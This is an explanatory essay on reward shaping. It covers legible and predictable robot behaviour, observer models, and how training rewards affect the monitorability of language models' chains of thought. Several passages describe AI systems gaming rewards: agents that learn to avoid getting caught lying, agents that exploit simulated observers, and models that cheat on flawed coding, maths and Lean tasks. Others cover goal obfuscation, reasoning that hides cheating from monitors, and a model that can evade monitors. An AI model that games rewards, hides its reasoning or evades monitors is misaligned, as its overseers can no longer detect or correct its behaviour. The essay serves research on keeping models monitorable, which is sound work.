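Byrnes also argues that a reward based only on visible behaviour leaves an important ambiguity. A designer can penalise only the lies that somebody detects, so the agent may learn to avoid getting caught. Its training record would then look the same as an honest agent's, except for the lies that nobody noticed.

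## Can an agent be rewarded for being predictable to people?

A designer who can't predict an agent's behavior from its reward may instead try to reward the agent for behaving in ways that people can anticipate. The shaping reward F then depends on what an observer can infer from watching the agent. To write such a reward, the designer has to choose what the observer should be able to infer and give the agent a model of how the observer infers it.

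### Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour

In 2013 Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legibility from predictability in robot motion, two properties that people tend to treat as one. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can quickly infer it from the start of the path. Motion is predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would have expected that path.

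Legibility and predictability can conflict. A robot arm reaching for the left of two neighbouring cups can swing wide to the left, which shows early which cup it will take. Someone who already knew the cup would have expected a straight reach, so the wide swing is more legible but less predictable.

Explicability is a later term for how closely an agent's behaviour matches what an observer expects. An explicable agent appears to have a sensible purpose, even if observers can't tell what it is.

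Between legibility and predictability lies a measure from Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*. They call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the overall task and has seen the first t actions can infer the rest:

P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | start, task, a₁, …, aₜ)

For example, a person cooking with a household robot may know that it will chop all the vegetables, but not in what order. The robot can choose an order and a first move that reveals it. When t = 0, the measure is ordinary predictability.

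### How an observer infers a goal

Most of these methods model the observer as applying Bayes' rule. The observer's belief in each goal is proportional to how likely the goal seemed beforehand, multiplied by how likely the path so far would be if the agent were pursuing that goal. The observer also assumes the agent is roughly efficient, and so considers wasteful paths less likely.

Suppose an agent on an open grid can move up, down, left or right. It has two possible goals, both four cells up, with one two cells to the left and the other two cells to the right. Each is six steps away, and the agent is heading for the one on the right. The observer starts with even odds. For each goal, the likelihood of a path falls as exp(−extra steps), where the extra steps are those the path so far has added to the shortest route to that goal.

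If the agent first steps up, it is five steps from both goals. It has wasted nothing in either case, so the odds stay even. If it first steps right, it is five steps from the right-hand goal and seven from the left-hand one. A trip to the left would now take eight steps instead of six, so the observer's belief in the right-hand goal becomes

1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

A second step to the right raises it to 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98.

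| Route to the right-hand goal | Belief after step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right twice, then up | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Up four times, then right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Both routes take six steps, so legibility costs nothing here.

Dragan and her colleagues summarise a whole path in one score. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) describes this score as the average belief in the true goal, weighted by the time remaining, so that earlier steps count for more. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five steps in the table, the first route scores 0.95 and the second 0.53.

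The grid also illustrates t-predictability. There are 15 shortest paths to the right-hand goal, and an observer who knows the goal considers them all equally likely. Six of these paths remain possible after two steps up, but only one remains after two steps right.

### Rewards based on the observer's belief

Miura and Zilberstein built a general framework for such problems in 2021, the observer-aware Markov decision process. It adds the observer's belief to the quantities that the agent's reward can depend on. To calculate the belief, the agent solves the task once for each goal the observer might have in mind. It then assumes that the observer expects a Boltzmann-rational agent:

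π_obs(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

A low temperature τ means that the observer expects few mistakes.

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended the framework to observers who see the agent only some of the time. The agent knows when it is visible, so it can choose where to appear. The thing the observer is trying to infer can also change from step to step, which makes it possible to reward predictable individual actions. Their rewards are all zero at best:

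- for legibility, minus the distance between the observer's belief and full certainty about the true goal
- for explicability, minus the probability the observer gives to the agent acting at random
- for predictability, minus the probability that the observer's best guess about the next action or position is wrong

On the open grid, the legibility reward would be −0.71 while the odds are even and −0.17 after a first step to the right. An agent that maximises such a reward has to track the observer's belief as well as its own position, so planning takes a lot of computation. With a fixed number of steps, the general problem is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

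A cheaper method leaves training alone and adjusts the finished policy. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, start with several trained policies, one of which the agent is following. They add a term to its action values:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

Here P(π | s, a) is the probability that an observer who sees action a in state s would pick out the agent's actual policy π from the set, and α sets the strength of the correction. On the open grid with α = 1, the correction is −0.13 for a first step right and −0.69 for a first step up. The two moves have equal action values, so the correction makes the agent go right. Because the method compares policies instead of destinations, it also works for agents with no final goal.

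Persiani and Hellström later presented this as one case of a broader design. In *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), the agent represents itself and its observer with two probability models of the same structure, and tries to keep them close. Comparing the models' goals gives legibility, and comparing their plans gives predictability. The paper's figures for legible movement come from the 2022 experiments, so they are not a second test.

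When the observer is another learning agent, the reward can instead pay for each reduction in the observer's doubt. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use

R′ = R + β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the observer's belief is from the agent's true goal. In the order they print its arguments, this divergence is infinite until the observer has ruled out every other goal. With the arguments swapped, it is −log of the belief in the true goal. A first step right on the open grid then earns 0.57β, and a first step up earns nothing.

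A penalty on the entropy rate of behaviour needs no model of goals or beliefs. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state, given the current one:

h = −Σ d(s) P(s′ | s) log₂ P(s′ | s)

The sum runs over all pairs of states, d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s, and P(s′ | s) combines the agent's randomness with the environment's. Suppose a robot on ice moves as intended 80% of the time and otherwise slips into one particular neighbouring cell. Each move on ice then adds 0.72 bits of uncertainty, while a move on dry floor adds none. The penalty would steer the robot towards dry floor and discourage random choices, whereas an entropy bonus encourages them.

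However, a low entropy rate makes an agent predictable only to someone who already knows its policy. An agent that takes the same strange route every time has an entropy rate of zero, and so does one that walks into the corridor's wall forever.

### What legibility costs

When the shortest path is ambiguous, an agent has to take a longer one to be legible. Suppose walls now surround the agent's starting cell. A narrow passage leads straight up for three cells before it opens out, and this is the only six-step route to either goal. A side passage to the right leads to the right-hand goal, but takes eight steps.

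On the direct route, the observer stays at even odds for three steps. The first step into the side passage also leaves the odds even, because the agent is then seven steps from either goal. The second step raises the observer's belief to 0.88, and the third raises it to 0.98.

The observer's doubt is 1 minus their belief in the true goal. Summed over the steps before arrival, doubt is 1.64 on the direct route and 0.71 on the side route. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step and c per unit of doubt, the side route reduces the doubt penalty by 0.93c but adds 2 steps, so the agent takes it only if c is above about 2.16. Taking it also makes the agent less predictable, because an observer who knew the goal would consider this particular route only e⁻², or about 0.14, times as likely as a direct one.

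An agent using the formula with α would never choose the side passage, however large α is, because the formula corrects only the value of the current action, and the first step into the passage reveals nothing. An agent has to plan ahead to accept a loss now for clarity later.

Lepers and colleagues measured this tradeoff in small mazes where the observer could not see most of the cells. Each move reduced the reward by 0.01. The table compares the best policy for the task alone with the one their planner found.

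| Property rewarded | Its reward, task-only policy | Its reward, observer-aware policy | Task reward, task-only policy | Task reward, observer-aware policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, goal on the left | −4.12 | −3.59 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Legibility, goal in the middle | −3.56 | −3.10 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Explicability | −1.51 | −1.05 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Predictable next action | −3.41 | −1.61 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
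| Predictable next position | −8.40 | −2.46 | −0.13 | −0.17 |

For legibility and the next action, the first two columns of figures also include the task reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the drop from −0.11 to −0.18 means the agent took roughly 20 moves instead of 12 to reach the middle goal. Rewarding explicability and predictable actions did not visibly reduce the task reward, because the agent could choose among routes of similar length.

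The explicable agent crossed the visible row at a cell consistent with all three possible goals. This quickly ruled out random behaviour but left the observer unsure of the goal until the agent arrived. The legible agent instead crossed at a cell that pointed to its own goal.

Persiani and Hellström tested their correction on an agent that earns reward for walking on cells of one colour in a tunnel with four colours and many obstacles. They measured legibility as the average probability that a simulated observer gives to the right colour, so guessing would score 0.25.

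| α | Legibility | Share of available reward collected | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

Most of the gain in legibility came by α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 5 added only 0.03, while crashes rose from 5% of runs to 13%. Even α = 0.1 raised crashes from 1% to 5%, although Persiani and Hellström say that the losses become noticeable only when α is high. In some layouts with a high α, the agent avoided the other colours so strongly that it never reached its own.

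### Why a potential cannot make optimal behaviour more legible

Potential-based shaping would avoid these losses because it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, but for the same reason it can't make optimal behaviour more legible. On the open grid, going right first and going up first are both optimal, and they stay tied under any potential. The potential may influence which one an agent learns, but it can't give the clearer one a higher return. Letting the potential depend on the observer's belief doesn't help, because the shaping rewards still cancel.

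A bonus outside the potential-based form can break the tie. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy under the base reward R, L(π) its legibility score, and c the weight on legibility. The agent maximises J(π) + cL(π). Let π₀ be the most legible of the policies that are optimal under R, and π₁ the policy the agent ends up with if training succeeds. Since π₁ has the highest sum,

J(π₁) + cL(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) + cL(π₀)

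and therefore

J(π₀) − J(π₁) ≤ c[L(π₁) − L(π₀)]

The agent gives up base return equal to at most c times the legibility it gains. If the second-best route has a base return at least Δ lower than the best, and no route is more legible than π₀ by more than D, then a weight below Δ/D only affects the choice between policies tied for the best base return. In the grid with walls, Δ is 2 and D is 0.93, so the threshold is again 2.16. With any higher weight, the agent gives up base return for legibility.

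A designer has to know the layout to calculate this threshold, as with the corridor bonus. In a task with many nearly equal routes, the safe weight may be too small to affect training.

The legibility term L has to be either a penalty for doubt about the agent's goal or a score that doesn't grow with the length of the path. In a method by Faria, Melo and Paiva, which Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is the probability of the true goal. If reaching the goal ended the episode, an agent with this reward could collect more of it by delaying its arrival while keeping its goal obvious.

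Liu and colleagues use the reward Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ, which is close to the Dₜ₋₁ − γDₜ that potential-based shaping would give with Φ = −D. As in the humanoid experiment, leaving out the discount factor adds a small term at every step, here a penalty of (1 − γ)Dₜ. If the observer is certain of the goal by the end, only this penalty can affect which policy is optimal. Much of the reward's effect in practice may therefore come from how it guides learning, as with potential-based shaping.

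The missing discount factor also undermines their argument that an agent can't profit from a loop if the observer's belief is the same each time the agent returns to a state. Suppose the agent on the open grid steps right and then back, with a discount factor of 0.9. It earns 0.57β and then loses 0.9 × 0.57β, or 0.51β, for a profit of about 0.06β. This did no harm in their maze, where each move had a penalty of 0.1 and the best β was 0.01. Without that penalty, the profit could keep an agent going back and forth.

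### When the observer is part of the task

Legibility and the base reward need not conflict if the task depends on what the observer does next. Liu and colleagues describe a leader that knows which exit to use and a follower that has to meet it there. If the leader takes its own shortest route, the follower can't tell two exits apart for five steps and has to make a detour, so the two agents need 18 moves in total. They need only 16 if the leader takes a longer but clearer route. A base reward that penalises both agents' moves already favours the clearer route, and potential-based shaping would preserve that preference.

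In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a leader and a follower learned to meet at one of four exits in a 10 × 16 maze. Without the legibility reward, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70% of episodes, and it took nearly half the journey to do so. As β rose, its accuracy approached 100% and the time it needed fell by almost half. But the pair did best on the task at β = 0.01. At 0.1, their performance fell significantly, even though the follower guessed the exit better. Liu and colleagues suggest that the leader had begun to prioritize showing its goal over reaching it.

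Their best agents scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for ordinary agents that learned independently. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the legibility reward, because the ordinary agents also had no way to recognise each other's goals. A fairer test is to set β to zero and keep everything else the same. With the SARSA learning algorithm, success was 15% without the legibility reward and 20% with it.

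### How well the observer models match people

The observers in all these experiments were programs, but Fisac and colleagues tested their model on people. Two hundred participants watched a robot visit some of the five or six targets on a screen, then predicted the order in which it would visit the rest. In the model, people expect short routes, and the probability of a route falls exponentially with its length. The model's estimates of how often participants would be right had a correlation of 0.87 with their actual accuracy.

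A robot that takes the shortest route through all the targets can be hard to predict. The t-predictable robots took a longer route if its first t targets made the remaining order obvious. People predicted best when the robot had planned for the number of targets they saw before predicting, whether that was one or two. When they saw two, however, the two-target robot's lead over the one-target robot was not statistically significant.

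People did not always like the robot they predicted best. The first two moves of the robot that had planned for two often looked irrational, and participants who saw both moves still complained of "weird starting points". They ranked it no higher than the robot that had planned for one. One person who saw fewer than two targets said it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". The robot's behaviour was predictable only to people who had the information its planner assumed they would have.

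In a second study, 14 people steered a small robot to switch off sensors before a larger robot reached the sensors. They completed more trials when the larger robot had planned for one observed target than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot that planned this way. So a team can benefit even when its robot acts less efficiently.

Wallkotter and colleagues compared ten legibility measures from six papers with people's guesses about which object a robot arm was reaching for. They filmed the arm as it moved towards one of three objects along eight hand-made paths, and cut each film at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the path. They recruited 640 people online to make the guesses. The legibility of each clip was the share of people who guessed correctly, and a good measure should rank the clips in roughly the order given by these shares.

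Most measures correlated only moderately with people's judgments, at around 0.5 in absolute value. The reward-based measures all correlated negatively, so they tended to give higher scores to clips that people found less clear.

Wallkotter and colleagues trace this to the other terms in those rewards. Each reward combines legibility with a penalty for long paths. People guess better after seeing more of a movement, but a clip that shows more of it has a longer path and so a larger penalty. With the weights from the original papers, the penalty outweighed the legibility term.

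This result is partly due to the test. A robot never has to choose between a quarter of a path and the whole path, so the negative correlations don't show that these rewards would make a robot harder to read. But they show that the total of a combined reward can be a poor measure of legibility, even when one term is meant to measure it. As with other shaping rewards, the designer should track that term separately, and preferably test it on people too.

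In a second study, 102 people watched two simulated movements from three angles. The angle affected how well people guessed, but only two of the ten measures accounted for it. The score from Dragan and her colleagues correlated negatively with people's responses, because it rated the straighter movement as more legible and people did not. This is weak evidence against the score, since the study used only two movements. The measure that agreed best with people in the first study is calculated partly from human guesses, so using it takes about as much effort as asking people directly.

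### Satisfying the model instead of the person

An agent rewarded for an observer's simulated belief has an incentive to find behaviour that raises that belief, even if the behaviour would not inform a person. This is a form of reward hacking in which the observer model is the faulty reward. It happened in the mazes of Lepers and colleagues, where the legible agent returned to the same visible cell several times before taking a hidden route. The simulated observer treated each appearance as further evidence about the goal, whereas a person might well have concluded that the robot was stuck.

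Their predictable agent failed more completely. When they rewarded it only for predictable actions, it moved to a hidden spot and pressed "down" forever, never reaching its goal. The observer was wrong about its location but predicted "down" correctly every time, so the agent lost no reward. Adding a penalty for moves to the reward fixed this because an endless path then builds up a large penalty, but it doesn't make the observer model more accurate.

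An honest agent can also be misled by mistakes in its model of the person watching. On the open grid, the agent predicts that its first step to the right will raise the person's belief in the right-hand goal to 0.88. If the person initially thinks the left-hand goal is nine times as likely as the right-hand one, the same step produces a belief of only 0.45. If the person starts out thinking all the goals are equally likely but knows of a third one, four cells directly to the right, the belief is 0.47. In both cases the agent would collect its full legibility reward while the person remained unsure.

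People may also interpret an agent differently once they know it is trying to be understood. The Bayesian observer assumes that the agent is only pursuing its goal, with occasional mistakes. A person who knows about the legibility reward could reasonably treat a detour as a signal, or suspect the agent is performing for them. Lepers and colleagues note a similar problem with obfuscation, in which the agent tries to hide its goal. They assume that the observer doesn't know about this, and dropping that assumption would require game theory.

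Changing the sign of the legibility reward is almost enough to reward obfuscation instead, so an agent that can calculate what makes its goal clear can also calculate what hides it. Explicability is an even weaker safeguard, because it rewards an agent for seeming to have a purpose rather than for revealing its actual one. A designer can check for both problems by asking people to predict the agent's next moves and its destination, then comparing their answers with the beliefs the model assigned to them. These people should vary in what they know and how much they see. Designers who reward a language model for readable written reasoning face a similar problem, because the judge in training differs from the eventual reader.

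## What do shaped rewards do to the reasoning that language models write?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring programs check this reasoning for mistakes or cheating, so designers have reason to shape it as well as the answer.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the earlier terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The base reward usually arrives with the last token. It may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The paper uses a discount factor of 1, so a potential-based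 shaping reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 once the text is complete.

If each extra sentence earns some reward, a language model can collect more by padding its text, much as the grid agents collected their bonus in a loop. The model can't return to an earlier state as those agents did, because its text only grows.

### Penalties and bonuses during writing

A length penalty subtracts a small amount c from the reward for every token, to save computing time. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time after 400 tokens of reasoning and 80% of the time after 50, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The shorter reasoning earns more on average once c exceeds 0.1/350, about 0.0003. Potential-based shaping cannot have this effect. If the potential Φ were −c times the number of tokens so far, the model would lose c on each token and get the whole amount back at the end. A designer who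 wants shorter reasoning therefore has to change the optimal policy.

Most training also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning. For each token, the model receives

−β log[π(s, a)/π_ref(s, a)]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to that token. The best policy under this penalty chooses a response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its base reward. For example, suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and only B earns a reward of 1. Without the penalty, the optimal policy always gives B. With β = 1 it gives B only 23% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. If the reference model writes ordinary prose, the penalty discourages reasoning in private shorthand, but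 it also discourages harmless changes.

Some developers reward readable reasoning directly. When the company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the model's reasoning tended to mix languages. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language and reported in 2025 that the change slightly reduced performance. Like the robot arm's penalty for jerky motion, this reward counts as shaping only if the designer doesn't want readability for its own sake.

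Other developers reward single steps of reasoning, to show the model where a solution went right or wrong. A direct bonus for each valid step encourages padding. If each valid step earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, a correct solution in 5 steps scores 1.5, while 20 valid but pointless steps before a wrong answer score 2. Using a potential avoids this by rewarding the change in Φ, an estimate of the chance that the text so far will lead to a correct answer. A step that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 then earns 0.3, and a pointless step earns nothing.

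### Spreading the final reward over the tokens

Koo and colleagues wanted feedback on every token without paying anyone to judge single steps. They used feature attribution methods, which explain a network's output by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. One method, SHAP, removes tokens in every combination and averages how much each token's presence changes the reward model's score. In their example, the text "I like apples" scores 2.1, of which "I" contributes 0.32, "like" 0.62 and "apples" 1.17.

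Their program converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 100%, here about 21%, 29% and 50%. It spreads a fraction w of the final reward over the tokens in these proportions and leaves the rest on the last token.

They argue that this is potential-based shaping and so preserves the optimal policy. In their proof, the potential of a state is the sum of the attributions of the tokens written so far, multiplied by a weight. However, the program calculates these attributions from the finished text, so they depend on tokens the model has not yet written. If the text had stopped at "I like", which scores 0.9 in the same example, the attribution for "I" would have been 0.35 instead of 0.32. The state after "I" therefore has no single potential, and Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply.

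Part of the result still holds, but for another reason. Because the shares add up to 1, the rewards for a finished text always add up to its original reward, wherever the program places them. The policies with the highest expected return from the prompt therefore stay the same. This argument depends on converting the attributions to shares. Raw attributions add up to the text's score minus the score of a fully masked text, and the masked text's score could vary with length.

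Even if shaping leaves the total reward for each response unchanged, it can change which choice is better partway through. Suppose a model has written one token and can finish with X, which earns 10, or Y, which earns 6. The attribution method gives the first token 80% of the credit with X, but only 20% with Y. Koo and colleagues set w to 0.8 in their experiments with fixed weights, which gives the following rewards in this example.

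| Second token | Total reward | Reward on first token | Reward on second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6.40 | 3.60 |
| Y | 6 | 0.96 | 5.04 |

PPO, the algorithm they used, normally evaluates a token using only the rewards from that token onwards. Choosing X as the second token also raises the first token's reward, but PPO doesn't count that increase when it evaluates the second token. When w is above about 0.59, PPO would therefore favour Y, although the text with X is better by 4. Forbes and colleagues found the same limit with intrinsic rewards, which they could make safe only if the rewards did not depend on later actions.

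Judging every token by the total for the whole text instead would remove the error, but it would also remove the benefit, because the total is the original reward. A safer design would use the reward model's score for the unfinished text as the potential. If the first token alone scored 7, it would receive a reward of 7, and the second would receive 3 for X or −1 for Y, which keeps the gap of 4.

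The experiments did not test for this fault, and their results did not show it. On a dataset of helpful conversations, models trained on the ordinary final reward had an average test score of 5.94, and models trained with SHAP scored 5.91. When a search procedure chose the weights for SHAP and a similar method, LIME, the score rose to 6.58. Adding a third source of credit lowered it to 5.74, probably because the search had too few trials to find good weights.

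These token rewards are "explainable" in the narrow sense that they describe what raised the reward model's score, not why the language model chose a token. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that the words such methods mark as important often differ from the ones people would choose. Converting the token rewards to shares can also reverse their meaning, because when a text has a negative reward, the formula as written gives the largest part of the penalty to the token that helped most.

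### Correcting the reward model

Spreading a reward over tokens can't fix a reward model that prefers the wrong texts. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. The models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), despite earlier attempts to remove these biases. Their scores also depended on the order of the answers and favoured the styles of particular language models.

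If a reward model adds 0.01 per word to its estimate of quality, a 100-word response of quality 5 scores 6, and a 200-word response of quality 4.5 scores 6.5. Potential-based shaping could not put the better response ahead, because both responses start from the same prompt and their scores would shift by the same amount.

Fein and colleagues' remedy, "mechanistic reward shaping", removes a known bias from the base reward by changing the trained reward model internally, rather than by adding a shaping reward F. It is meant to change which policy is optimal. In their tests it needed few labelled examples, reduced the targeted biases without making the scores less accurate in general, and worked on data unlike those examples. They propose it only for simple biases, where the reward model has learned to rely on an irrelevant feature that often accompanies good answers. A designer also has to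 discover a bias before correcting it.

### What it costs to be easy to check

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that others could check. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to recognise correct solutions. The prover was sometimes rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and sometimes for wrong ones that it accepted, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. As training went on, people with little time also became better at judging the correct solutions, so the verifier was a useful stand-in for human readers, unlike several of the observer models for robots.

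The prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone, though that model's solutions were harder for people to check. The prover also wrote its solutions for a reader, whereas a chain of thought is mainly a means of reaching an answer. A chain of thought can be easy to follow and still leave out information that a monitor needs.

MacDermott, Wei and colleagues tested for such omissions in December 2025 by measuring whether a monitor could predict a hidden variable that mattered to the task from a model's reasoning. They compared the results under different training rewards.

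| Training incentive | Effect on the monitor's predictions |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | No consistent effect |
| Penalty for drifting from the reference model | No consistent effect |
| Penalty when the monitor predicts correctly | Worse |
| Reward for being easy to monitor | No reliable improvement |

These comparisons control for task accuracy, because a penalty that only made the model worse at the task might otherwise seem to make it harder to monitor. The first two rows are reassuring about moderate use of common penalties, but a stronger length penalty could still leave too little text to predict anything from. The last row is discouraging for designers who hope to add monitorability to the reward.

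### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, had more success with a different reward. They start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, then

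I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The information that reasoning gives about a model's output consists of information about the property a monitor checks for, such as cheating, and information about the rest of the output. Reasoning that gives no information about the output therefore can't help the monitor, but informative reasoning may not help either. Suppose a model writes either an honest or a cheating program in one of two layouts, with all four combinations equally likely. Reasoning that mentions only the layout gives one bit of information about the output and none about cheating.

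Anwar and colleagues reward the left side because it requires no labels for cheating. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought and outputs. The reward for output i is based on

log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log[average of π(oᵢ | zₖ, x) over all 16 chains]

The first term is high if the output is likely after its own reasoning, and the second lowers the reward if the output is just as likely after the other samples of reasoning. For example, if an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other 15 samples, the average over all 16 is 0.15 and the result is log(0.9/0.15), or about 1.8. If the probability is 0.9 after all 16, the result is 0. The program divides this number by the output's length, scales it and caps it before adding it to the task reward.

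This bonus is not potential-based, and a model that gives the same correct answer every time earns nothing from it. A model could therefore increase its total reward by varying its answers, although the cap limits how much task reward it could give up and still come out ahead.

They tested the bonus on three tasks with flawed rewards. In a coding task, the reward depended only on two tests that the model could see. In a task with hard mathematics problems, the reward accepted some wrong answers as well as the right one. In the third, the model had to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the reward checked the grammar but not the meaning. A monitor, itself a language model, read the reasoning and judged whether the model was cheating.

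When models were trained with the task reward alone, the monitor became much less accurate on the mathematics and Lean tasks. Adding a reward for reasoning that the monitor did not flag made it less accurate on all three tasks. Penalising suspect reasoning can stop a model from writing it without changing what the model does.

When Anwar and colleagues kept that reward and added their bonus, the monitor remained accurate. The model stopped cheating on the coding task and never started cheating on the mathematics task. It still cheated on the Lean task, but substantially less. The amount of shared information correlated poorly with the monitor's accuracy on that task, so the bonus may have guided training less well there.

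Another language model scored the final reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how completely it explained the answer). Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, but coverage varied.

| Reward | Coverage, coding | Coverage, mathematics | Coverage, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and bonus | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

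A reward for readability would have had almost no room to improve the reasoning here, even where the reasoning left out most of the explanation. Coverage scores can also be misleading. In mathematics, the monitor reward raised coverage almost as much as the full combination did, but it made the monitor less accurate. To find out whether reasoning helps predict a model's behavior, a designer has to test predictions based on that reasoning.

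Anwar and colleagues' results conflict with the finding by MacDermott and colleagues that rewarding monitorability did not reliably help. One possible reason is that Anwar and colleagues mainly prevented other rewards from reducing monitorability, which may be easier than improving reasoning that is already fairly informative. Their main experiments also used models with only 7 billion parameters.

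In a further test, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, was trained on science questions and told how the evaluator worked. The share of its chains of thought that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% with one prompt and to 26.0% with a more detailed one. A judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the evaluator in only about 1% of cases, and the estimated information rose only slightly. But the repetition suggests that a model could learn to satisfy this bonus without explaining more. The bonus may also reduce accuracy. The model answered 81.6% of questions correctly with the bonus and an ordinary prompt, compared with 91.4% with the task reward alone, but it scored at least 90% with the prompts that described the evaluator.

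### How monitorable are large models?

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes a broader test from OpenAI, with three kinds of evaluation. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can detect the effect on the model's reasoning. Others use problems with few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model followed. In the rest, the monitor has to predict a property of the output, such as whether it cheats. The main score, the squared geometric mean, is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0.

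OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports results from 13 such evaluations. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, which is a reason to be careful with length penalties. A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The drawbacks of choosing the smaller model, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax", include more computing and slightly lower ability.

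OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early in training and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two runs and that larger ones might reduce monitorability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths, so the decline isn't simply a result of Astra writing less.

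A model can be less monitorable without behaving worse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so. But lower monitorability makes good results like these harder to confirm, because a monitor that misses more cheating also reports less of it.

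### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's current policy is to avoid shaping the chain of thought through graders, the programs that score a model's work during training. Under reinforcement learning guidelines it published on 29 September 2026, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see the reasoning, so that training doesn't teach models to evade monitors. Graders should instead penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and developers should clean up training tasks that reward such exploits. The guidelines are meant to support safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

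The rule against grading a model's chain of thought (CoT) is easy to break by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses training runs for several recent OpenAI models in which graders had seen the CoT. OpenAI had concluded that this did not damage monitorability, and the outside reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

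Hiding the reasoning from graders removes only one source of pressure on it. The monitor's accuracy in the mathematics and Lean experiments fell even when the task reward was the only reward, and a length penalty affects the reasoning even if no grader reads it. The bonus from Anwar and colleagues would also comply with the guideline, since it uses the model's own probabilities, but it still trains the reasoning and could have side effects.

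The decline also has causes other than rewards. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers who compared models from GPT-5 to Astra attributed the loss of transparency to greater ability, architecture, training methods and efforts to reduce computing costs. A more capable model can solve harder problems without writing down the intermediate steps, so its written reasoning may become less informative even if its rewards stay the same. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It still aims to preserve monitorability, but since the Astra results it has also called for ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.
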